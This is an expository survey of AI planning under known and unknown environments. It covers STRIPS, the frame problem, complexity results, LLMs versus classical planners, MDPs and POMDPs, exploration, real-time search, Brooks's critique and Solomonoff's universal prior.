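A STRIPS state is a list of the conditions that are true. An operator has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it, an add list of conditions it makes true, and a delete list of conditions it makes false. When the agent uses an operator in state $S$, the next state is $S$ with the delete list removed and the add list included.

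Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives an example with three blocks. C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The operator that moves C from A to the table looks like this:

- Preconditions: C is on A; nothing is on C.
- Add: C is on the table; nothing is on A.
- Delete: C is on A.

In a planning problem called the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The solution is to put C on the table, B on C, and then A on B. A program that achieves its goals one at a time doesn't find this solution. If it first gets A onto B, it must take A off again to move B. If it first puts B on C, A is under both blocks, and the program must take B off again to reach A.

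Classical planning, the field that grew out of STRIPS, makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and operators.
- The agent knows the initial state completely.
- It knows every operator, and each operator has exactly one result in a given state.
- Nothing changes except through the agent's own actions.
- Actions happen one at a time, and their duration doesn't matter.
- The goal is a condition on the final state.

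Under these assumptions, a plan is a chain of actions that the agent can choose before it starts acting. Classical planning therefore keeps two of the three conditions, a known environment and a deterministic one, and drops only unlimited computing.

### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that actions are difficult to describe in formal logic, even in a known world. The statement that moving C to the table puts C on the table doesn't imply that B is still where it was. A logician has to state that too, along with everything else the action leaves unchanged, which is known as the frame problem.

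Bylander's description of the three blocks has 12 conditions and 18 operators, which makes 216 operator-condition pairs. The operator changes the condition in 60 of these pairs. Each of the other 156 needs a statement that the operator leaves the condition unchanged. With 100 blocks there are almost ten billion pairs, and nearly all of them need such a statement.

STRIPS avoids this by assuming that a condition on neither list stays as it was. This assumption was harder to express as a rule of logic. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott considered a program that assumes as few changes as possible. Given a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim, the program can conclude that the victim dies. But it can also conclude that the gun somehow came unloaded during the wait and the victim survived, because both versions contain equally few unexplained changes. Raymond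 Reiter offered a solution in 1991, with one axiom for each condition. Under this axiom, the condition is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action didn't make it false.

This works when someone has listed all the direct effects, but actions also have side effects. Moving a tray moves the cups on it, and the programmer must either mention the cups in the operator or supply general rules from which the program can infer that they move. Such rules can be ambiguous. Bylander's example is a rule that at least one of A, B and C must be true. If only A is true and an operator deletes it, the rule does not determine whether B or C becomes true. He resolves the ambiguity by ranking the conditions in advance.

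Daniel Dennett and other philosophers took the frame problem more broadly, as the question of how an agent can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant to an action without going through them all. A planning program's list of operators doesn't answer this question, because the programmer has already decided what is relevant and so has done part of the intelligent work. Similarly, most of the difficulty in Newell and Simon's chessboard problem lies in thinking to count colours. Newell and Simon acknowledged that finding a good representation may itself be a search, and that researchers had hardly begun to study it.

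### How hard planning is in a known world

Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, even when the whole problem has been written down correctly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, and unlike $2^n$). A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, in that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others.

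Planning needs little memory because a program can check for a plan by repeatedly splitting it in half. With $n$ conditions there are $2^n$ possible states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than $2^n$ steps. To check whether a plan of that length leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks both halves the same way. Each halving adds only one more $n$-bit state to remember, and about $n$ halvings are enough, so memory grows roughly as $n^2$, although the running time is enormous.

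For the other half of the proof, Bylander expressed the operation of a computer as a planning problem. Conditions record the contents of each memory cell, operators carry out the steps of the computation, and the goal is for the computer to accept its input. A fast general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists believe such a planner is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

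This is consistent with the success of A*, which is fast relative to the number of states. Fifty true-or-false conditions fit on a page but allow about $10^{15}$ states. Sometimes even the shortest plan is too long to be practical. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs has a short description but takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve.

Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes tractable if each operator has a single effect and requires conditions only to be true, never false. A slightly modified blocks world meets this restriction, and one can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, though finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Planning also becomes tractable if operators have no preconditions at all. Bylander remarks that, of the easy cases he found, only this last one appears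 easy to solve by means-ends analysis.

He called these results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in every domain, and argued that no theory can explain intelligence by computations that no creature has time for. But his theorem concerns the worst case, so heuristics could still solve most problems and fail on some. He cites his own finding that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. If most computer scientists are right, the theorem rules out a planner that is always fast and always correct, so planning requires heuristics even with complete knowledge of the world.

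### Language models on the same tasks

For decades, specialised search programs were almost the only systems that did these tasks well. Large language models, which produce text one piece at a time, did badly on them until recently. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine such models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, in five domains. It concluded that the models showed promise but needed to work with classical planners to be reliable.

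Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report different results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now includes a model from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including blocks, elevators and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each language model received the tasks in a formal language descended from STRIPS and had one attempt at each, without tools. A separate program checked every step of its plans. The planners had half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, the team replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a planner but prevents a language model from using the meaning of words such as "drive".

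| System | Tasks solved | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 11 tasks out of 360, from single attempts, is small, but the two systems differed much more within individual domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Still, the best language models had clearly caught up with the best planners at finding some valid plan, and companies have released stronger models since.

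Classical planners keep other advantages over language models. They typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while the models require clusters of specialised chips. A language model does not guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan when one exists. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan worked, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan.

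It is less clear how the models do it. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised Sokoban and three other domains even under random names, so it may have drawn on examples from its training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved in them with ordinary names. In the blocks domain it often put every block on the table and then built the stacks, the same shortcut that makes Bylander's version tractable. It also wrote much more reasoning text per task with random names. That fits Newell and Simon's view that a solver searches more when it knows less, although longer text is only indirect evidence of more search.

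## 1957 to 1998: chance, hidden states and unknown rules

Planners from STRIPS to Scorpion Maidu, and the language models that now compete with them, work on tasks where every action has one certain result. For example, a gripper in the blocks world never drops a block. If actions can go wrong or the agent can't see everything that matters, a chain of actions may no longer be the right thing to search for.

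In the two-door example, an agent that searched only for chains lost 0.4 in expected reward. The prize was worth 1 and was equally likely to be behind either door, and looking first reduced the reward by 0.1. The best chain had an expected reward of 0.5, while the policy of looking first had 0.9.

The gap arises because the policy carries out "look, open left" on some occasions and "look, open right" on others, and it chooses each one exactly when it succeeds. Let $P(o)$ be the probability that the keyhole shows $o$, and $r(o,a)$ the reward for then opening door $a$. Leaving out the cost of looking, the best chain and the best policy earn

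$$\max_a \sum_o P(o)\,r(o,a) = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a r(o,a) = 1.$$

With a chain, the agent chooses one door for both cases and then averages the results, whereas a policy lets it choose a door for each case separately. The policy's total can never be smaller than the chain's, and in this example looking first is worthwhile if the penalty for looking is below 0.5.

The agent therefore has to search among policies. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) reach this conclusion in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* for robots whose wheels slip and whose sensors misidentify corridors. They define a plan as a mapping from situations to actions, because a fixed sequence of actions may rarely run as expected.

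Searching among policies could take far more work than searching among chains. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are 1,024 chains but $2^{1023}$ policies, or about $10^{308}$. But the agent doesn't have to compare the policies one by one.

### The Bellman equation and expectimax

In 1957 Bellman extended his method to decisions with chance outcomes, in what researchers now call a Markov decision process. The agent always sees the current state $s$. If it takes action $a$, it receives an expected reward $R(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. These numbers depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. With $t$ steps left and a discount factor $\gamma$, the best expected reward is

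$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation. It differs from the deterministic version in averaging over the next states.

Suppose an agent wants to get past a jammed door and receives a reward of 10 on the other side. A push subtracts 1 from the reward and opens the door half the time. A detour subtracts 3 and always works. With one step left, the detour is worth $10 - 3 = 7$ and a push only $-1 + 5 = 4$, so the agent takes the detour. With two steps left, a push is worth $4 + \tfrac12 \times 7 = 7.5$, because the agent can still take the detour if the push fails. With three steps left, a push is worth 7.75, and the value keeps rising towards 8 as more steps are added, so an agent with unlimited time should always push.

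Repeating this calculation with more and more steps is called value iteration. With a finite horizon, the best action in a state may depend on how much time remains. Ronald Howard showed that with an infinite horizon and discounting, some best policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Kaelbling and colleagues also give a rule for stopping early. If one more round changes no value by more than $\epsilon$, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by less than $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the shortfall is less than 0.38.

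Sometimes no short description of the present state is available, and the agent has only its history $h$. It then uses expectimax, for which Hutter cites a 1966 paper by Donald Michie. If $\mu(o,r \mid h,a)$ is the known probability of observation $o$ and reward $r$ after action $a$, the value of the history in cycle $k$ is

$$V_k(h) = \max_a \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\big[\,r + V_{k+1}(haor)\,\big],$$

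and $V_{m+1} = 0$ after the last cycle $m$. Written out in full, the formula alternates a maximum with a sum for each cycle. The order has to follow the order of events, since an agent chooses its second action after it has seen the first response. If all the maxima came first, the formula would give the best chain. If all the sums came first, it would give the reward of an agent that could foresee every chance event.

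In the door problem, expectimax starts with the last decision. If looking reveals the prize on the left, opening the left door is worth 1 and opening the right door is worth 0. If looking reveals nothing, these values are reversed. The better door is worth 1 in both cases, so the average is also 1, and subtracting the 0.1 penalty for looking leaves 0.9. Opening a door without looking is worth only 0.5, so the agent looks first.

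In the ten-step problem, expectimax examines $4^{10}$, or about a million, complete histories instead of $10^{308}$ policies, but the number of histories quadruples with each additional step. Hutter points out that if the agent's life consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, the best move in one game does not depend on the next game, so the agent only needs to look ahead to the end of the current one.

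### Hidden states

Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in a large office building. It has a correct map, but many corridors look alike, and it may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A rule that responds only to the latest observation would make the robot do the same thing in both places, so it must use its memory to do better.

The model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. In a POMDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The model extends a Markov decision process with a set of observations and the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

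The agent keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, the factor $O$ measures how well each state fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

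In an example from the same paper, four squares lie in a row and the third is the goal. The other three look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to being in each of the three identical squares, and then tries to move east.

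| Square | Before the move | After the move | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to 0.736, because not seeing the goal is also evidence about where it is.

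The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The problem with hidden states therefore becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows its belief. The reward is the average of $R(s,a)$ under the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn rewards for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs give the true chances of being in each state because they come from a correct model. If the model is wrong, the agent can expect rewards because it wrongly believes that it is in a good state.

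The agent also needs no special rule for when to gather information. Most actions change both the world and the agent's knowledge: stopping to ask the way delays the robot, and crashing into a wall tells it that the corridor is a dead end. The calculation counts both effects. Suppose the agent at the two doors believes with probability $p$ that the prize is on the left. Opening left is worth $p$, opening right is worth $1-p$, and looking first is worth 0.9, so the best value is

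$$V(p) = \max(p,\; 1-p,\; 0.9).$$

The agent should look if $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise open the likelier door.

The value of each of these three policies is a straight line in $p$, and the best value follows whichever line is highest. For every finite horizon, a policy's value is linear in the belief, so a program can describe the best value for infinitely many beliefs with a finite set of policies. It can drop any policy that is not the best at any belief, such as looking and then opening the left door regardless, which is worth $p - 0.1$. Kaelbling and colleagues' method, the witness algorithm, builds up the set of useful policies gradually by looking for a belief at which another policy would have a higher value than any found so far. It was faster than earlier methods in experiments, but the set of useful policies can be very large.

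### How hard it is to plan with hidden states

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis established the basic complexity results for a finite horizon in 1987. Bovy, Probine and colleagues summarise these results and add new ones in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026). They measure computation relative to the size of a full table of states and transitions, whereas Bylander measured it relative to the size of a short list of conditions and operators, so the results are not directly comparable.

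If the agent sees the state, the problem is in P, so a program can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table and the horizon. If the agent sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. The agent then has no observations to respond to, so its policy is an action chain. A program can check a given chain quickly by updating the belief one step at a time, but no known method always finds a good chain quickly. The problem is also NP-complete when actions and observations involve no chance and the agent is uncertain only about the initial state.

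Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete in the general case, with partial observations and chance. A policy needs a separate branch for each sequence of observations, so it may be too large to write down. Expectimax can still find the best policy's value with little memory, because it holds only one branch at a time.

Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem remains PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE) even when the agent sees its true state half the time. In some runs the agent never sees its state, and planning for those runs requires solving the original problem.

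An agent with unlimited computing can finish the calculation when the horizon is finite, but it may not be able to when the number of steps has no limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no program can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for policies in infinite-horizon POMDPs, whether the agent counts total, discounted or average reward. Their longer article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, attributes the difficulty to the combination of an infinite or indefinite horizon and only probabilistic information about the state.

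The proof uses probabilistic finite automata. These have a few states, read a string of symbols, and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The question is whether any string brings the automaton to an accepting state with a probability above some threshold. If the symbols are actions, the string is a blind agent's chain of actions. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda showed in 1969 that no program can always answer this question, according to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2025).

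Rote's own proof starts from a word puzzle, the Post correspondence problem. The player gets a list of word pairs and must choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same as the second words joined together. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking the first pair and then the second works, because a + ba and ab + a both spell "aba". No program can decide for every list whether a solution exists.

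Rote turns each pair into a symbol for the automaton and writes the words as digits. After a sequence of pairs has produced the joined words $v$ and $w$, what counts is the sign of

$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2,$$

where $0.v$ is the decimal fraction with the digits of $v$, and $|v|$ is their number. If the words are the same, the bracket is zero and a tiny positive amount remains. If they differ, the squared difference is always larger than that amount. After some further steps that make all the numbers into proper probabilities, the automaton accepts with a probability above 1/7 exactly when the sequence solves the puzzle.

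This automaton has only seven states and fixed transition probabilities, and only its starting probabilities vary from case to case. But seven states allow infinitely many beliefs, and the digits of those beliefs can store words of any length. An agent may therefore know every rule of a tiny environment and have unlimited computing, and still have no general method for finding out whether a good enough plan exists. In the betting game on whether programs stop, by contrast, no program could compute the environment itself.

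An agent with discounted rewards can still approximate the best value by planning only a limited number of steps ahead, as in a deterministic environment. But it can't always decide whether the best value is just above or just below a given number. If rewards aren't discounted, even approximating the best value is undecidable in general. Bovy and colleagues note that some questions, such as whether the agent can make sure it reaches a goal, become decidable again if every state has some chance of being revealed.

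### Exploration and exploitation

So far the agent has known the probabilities. If it doesn't know them, it can learn them only by acting, and the actions it tries in order to learn may not be the ones that bring the most reward.

Statisticians study the simplest version as the bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Suppose machine A always pays 0.6, and machine B either pays 1 every time or never pays, with equal probability. B's expected payment is 0.5, so an agent with one pull left should choose A. If an agent with $m$ pulls tries B first, it learns which kind of machine B is. It then either stays with B and earns $m$ in total, or switches to A and earns $0.6(m-1)$. On average it earns $0.8m - 0.3$, compared with $0.6m$ from A alone. Trying B first therefore earns more on average with two pulls (1.3 compared with 1.2) and much more with a hundred (79.7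 compared with 60).

Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best now, and exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal. In this example, as with the keyhole, expectimax needs no special rule to choose between them. But the choice depends on what the agent believed at the start. Suppose B pays 1 with some fixed probability, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. B's expected payment is still 0.5, but one pull reveals much less than before. With three pulls, the agent should stay with A (an expected total of 1.8, against 1.78 for trying B first). Only with four should it try B first (2.43 against 2.4).

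These calculations grow quickly as the number of machines increases. In the 1970s John Gittins found a shortcut that works when rewards are discounted and the machines are independent and change only when the agent plays them. The agent calculates an index for each machine separately and always plays the one with the highest index. The shortcut does not carry over to environments where an action changes what is available later, such as most planning problems.

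Control engineers met the same conflict. Suppose a controller has to bring a needle to zero with a knob, and the needle stands at 1. Turning the knob by $u$ moves the needle by $u$, always up or always down, but the controller doesn't know which and considers both equally likely. It pays the square of the needle's distance from zero at each step. After a turn of $u$, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac12 (1+u)^2 + \tfrac12 (1-u)^2 = 1 + u^2.$$

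A controller that minimises only the next cost will leave the knob alone. It learns nothing from this, so it never touches the knob and pays 1 at every step. A turn of 0.1 has an expected cost of 1.01 and reveals the direction, after which the controller can bring the needle to zero and keep it there. Over ten steps it pays 1.01 instead of 10. (With noisy measurements a very small turn would reveal little, so the controller would have to pay for a larger one.)

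In papers of 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control because the controller's signal has to both steer the system and investigate it. Bellman treated similar problems in a 1961 book on adaptive control by including what the controller knows in the state, so that the equation for known problems applies again.

### A prior over a list of models

Bellman's idea works for any list of possible environments. The agent gives each model $i$ on the list a weight $w_i$, its prior probability. It then treats "which model is true" as a hidden part of the state that never changes. After an action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

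$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, P_i(o \mid h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(o \mid h,a)}.$$

The unknown environment is now a known problem over beliefs, which expectimax can solve for any finite horizon. Hutter proves that planning with the weighted average of the models gives the same actions as choosing the policy with the best average result across them.

Suppose the agent opens one door a day and considers three rules equally likely. The prize may always be on the left, it may alternate between the sides starting on the left, or it may start on the left and then appear each day behind the door that the agent didn't open the day before. On the first day all three rules put the prize on the left, so the agent opens the left door and wins. On the second day the last two rules put it on the right, so the agent opens the right door and wins with probability 2/3. If it finds nothing, it knows that the first rule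 is true. If it wins, the other two rules remain, and they predict the same door as long as the agent keeps switching. Either way, the agent wins every day from then on, even if it never learns which of the last two rules is true. Over ten days it expects $1 + \tfrac23 + 8 \approx 9.67$ wins.

Suppose the prize actually changes sides every three days. On the second day the agent opens the right door and finds nothing, which leaves only "always left". The third day fits that rule. On the fourth day the prize is on the right, every rule on the list has probability zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. If the rules allowed for occasional errors, the formula would still work, but the agent could only shift its belief among three wrong rules.

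Bayes' rule can't add missing models to the list, because it only redistributes weight among the models already there. A longer list takes more computing, and any finite list leaves out most possibilities. The weights matter too, as the two versions of machine B show. Solomonoff's universal prior, which dates from the 1960s, puts every computable model on the list.

An agent can also use a list without weights, by choosing the policy that does best in the worst environment on it. Bovy and colleagues study this version, which is again PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors and the agent can't look before choosing. Always opening the left door earns 0 in the worst case, while tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average wherever the prize is. Randomness therefore helps an agent that plans for the worst case, although it gives no advantage to one that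 maximises its expected reward under a prior. This agent, too, has no guarantee if the true environment is missing from the list.

Reinforcement learning programs can avoid listing models. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action in each state directly from the rewards that follow. In a finite Markov decision process, its estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and changes its estimates by suitably shrinking amounts. This requires states to recur and the agent to be able to recognise them. Hutter objected in 2003 that the learning methods of the time worked only in restricted domains, explored poorly, or could fail to settle on an answer.

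### Search without a map

Heuristic search normally takes place inside the computer, so exploring a dead end with A* wastes only a little time. In *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Korf (1987) pointed out that such methods can't commit to a first move until they have found a complete solution, and considered agents that must act while still searching.

Korf's best-known algorithm for this, Learning Real-Time A* or LRTA*, appeared in 1990. The agent starts with an estimate $h$ of the distance from each place to the goal. At every step it does the following:

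1. For each neighbouring place, it adds the cost of moving there to that place's estimate.
2. It replaces the estimate for its present place with the smallest of these sums.
3. It moves to the neighbour that gave the smallest sum.

Suppose three places, V, W and X, lie in a row, one step apart. The goal is three steps beyond V, while X is a dead end that is close to the goal in a straight line. The estimated distances to the goal are 3 for V, 3 for W and 2 for X. An agent at W compares $1+3$ for V with $1+2$ for X and goes to X. From there it can only return to W, so it raises X's estimate to $1+3 = 4$ and goes back. At W, V still gives 4 but X now gives 5. The agent raises W's estimate to 4, which is the true distance, and goes to V.

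A greedy agent with fixed estimates would walk back and forth between W and X forever. LRTA* escapes because each visit makes a misleading place look worse. If the number of places is finite, every step has a positive cost, and the goal can be reached from everywhere, the agent always gets there eventually. If its estimates never exceed the true distances, repeated trips eventually lead it to a shortest path, though it may visit the same places many times first. If the agent doesn't know where an untried action leads, it can assume that the action leads straight towards the goal, which encourages it to explore.

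X was a cul-de-sac from which the agent could return. A dead end in the stricter sense is a place from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as the bottom of a cliff. LRTA* has no remedy for such dead ends. In the lecture slides *Real Time Search* (2019), the algorithm stops with a failure when a place has no successor.

No other algorithm can do better in every case. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* explains why with an adversary argument. Suppose two environments each have a left path and a right path. In one, the left path leads to the goal and the right path to a dead end, and in the other it is the reverse. The agent can't observe any difference between them before choosing, so an algorithm without randomness makes the same choice in both and fails in one. The adversary is an imagined opponent who builds the environment as the agent explores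 it and puts the dead end behind whichever path the agent takes.

Tossing a coin gives the agent an even chance in both environments, but after ten such forks in a row its chance of survival is less than one in a thousand. A prior helps if it favours the environments that actually occur. An agent that considers cliffs more likely on the right will go left and usually survive, but it will still die in the environment where the cliff is on the left. Unlimited computing doesn't help either, because the agent lacks information that it could get only by taking the risk. (The same difficulty returns for agents with a universal prior.)

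Researchers therefore often assume that the environment is safely explorable, meaning that the agent can reach a goal from every place it might get to. This guarantees that the agent will succeed, but its path can be many times longer than the shortest one, because an adversary can put a long wall in its way and place the gap at whichever end the agent tries last.

### Brooks's objection to planning

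Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, disagreed with the premise of the whole approach. In essays published in 1991, he argued that a robot does not need an internal model to search through, because it can keep looking at the world itself. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

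Brooks objected in particular to the assumption that an agent needs an objective model of the world, divided into separate objects that it identifies and tracks over time. In the blocks world, the programmer has made that division. A real robot has to identify the blocks in camera images, and the blocks may move while it plans. Brooks considered this the difficult part of intelligence, and thought that researchers who started from a finished description had skipped it. A historical survey named after his essay *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later complaint that critics often took him to reject all representation.

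Defenders of planning replied that a robot's senses often don't show what it needs to know. The robot on the fourth floor must remember how it got there, and once it keeps a belief about where it is, it has a model. Matthew Ginsberg also argued in 1989 that preparing a reaction to every possible situation is not feasible, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things the agent can sense. Brooks could answer that simple behaviours respond to a few sensors at a time and don't need a table of all the situations. But someone still has to find behaviours that work well together, which is itself a hard search when rewards are long delayed.

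*Intelligence without Robots*, a direct reply to Brooks, disputed his demand for physical machines. It proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, where experiments cost much less than with robots. An agent in such an environment can read the state of a file exactly, which avoids much of the difficulty of using cameras. This answers the claim that AI research needs robots, but not the claim that robots do better without planning.

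Planning can also help an agent avoid dead ends, which are states it cannot recover from. An agent without a model learns about a cliff by falling off it, while an agent with a correct model can predict the fall in a simulation and stay away. This advantage disappears if the model leaves out the cliff. Brooks's robots did well without planning ahead when walking and avoiding obstacles, where mistakes do little damage and sensors detect them at once. In the 1990s many roboticists combined the two approaches, using fast reactions for moving around and a slower planner for choosing where to go. In most of these robots, the planner still used a model that a programmer had written by hand.

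## 1964 to 1978: Solomonoff's prediction of unknown computable sequences

An agent without a hand-written model can start with a weighted list of candidate models, but the true one may be missing. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that contains every model a computer could calculate. He first described the idea in a 1960 report, published it at length in 1964, and in 1978 proved how quickly its predictions approach the truth.

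Solomonoff's prediction problem does not include actions. A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. The predictions have no effect on the sequence, so a wrong one cannot leave the predictor in a situation it can't escape, and the predictor has no reason to explore. The sequence may follow a fixed rule or involve chance, as long as some program can calculate the probabilities.

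### A weight for every program

The method needs a reference computer. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe the usual kind, a machine with unlimited working memory that reads bits from an input tape and writes to an output tape, where it can't change what it has written. Such a machine $U$ is universal if it can imitate every other machine $T$ of this kind. This means that each $T$ has an interpreter, a string of bits $q$, such that for every program $p$, $U$ prints the same output for $q$ followed by $p$ as $T$ prints for $p$ alone.

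Now suppose that the bits on $U$'s input tape come from tosses of a fair coin. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$'s output starts with the string $x$. A particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that $U$ prints $x$, and possibly more, when it reads $p$. To avoid counting the same tosses twice, the sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to a shorter one that already prints $x$. Short programs get more weight because they are likelier to come up by chance. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$.

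Suppose the predictor has seen 010101 and only two programs are still consistent with it. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 12 bits long and prints 010101 followed by ones. Their weights are $2^{-5}$ and $2^{-12}$, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is

$$\frac{2^{-5}}{2^{-5}+2^{-12}} = \frac{128}{129} \approx 0.992.$$

If a 0 arrives, the longer program drops out. If a 1 arrives, the shorter one does, and the predictor expects ones from then on. (On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence. Some of them print 010101 and then copy the remaining coin tosses, so $M$ never becomes completely certain.)

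The method keeps every program that fits the data but gives shorter ones more weight, following Occam's razor. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that predicting with the shortest program alone is good enough in the vast majority of cases, because that program usually has most of the weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A million repetitions of 01 have a low complexity. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff introduced this complexity only to help define his prior. Andrei Kolmogorov and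 Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently later in the 1960s. No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$, because it would have to determine whether any of the shorter programs that are still running will eventually print $x$.

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing anything else. If a program prints $x$ and nothing more, its weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so

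$$M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x).$$

For an ordinary probability distribution over sequences, called a measure, the two sides would be equal. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970 by using semimeasures, which allow the left side to be smaller. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that print $x$. The total only rises and approaches $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how far below $M(x)$ it still is.

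The prior also covers sequences that involve chance. For example, a machine could read two coin tosses at a time and print 0 if both are tails and 1 otherwise, which imitates a coin that lands heads three times in four. Every machine fed with coin tosses produces some semimeasure $\nu_i$ in this way, and $U$ imitates that machine whenever the tosses happen to start with its interpreter. $M$ is therefore a weighted average,

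$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x),$$

just like a prior over a short list of door rules, except that the list is infinite. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a theorem that the two descriptions are equivalent. Universal machines fed with coin tosses produce the same class of priors as averages of this kind with computable weights.

### Why the errors have a finite total

Suppose the sequence comes from a computable measure $\mu$. Some machine turns coin tosses into sequences with this distribution. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of its shortest interpreter on $U$. The coin tosses begin with that interpreter with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and if they do, the output begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. All other programs can only add to this, so

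$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This property, called dominance, means that $M$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, however long the string is. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

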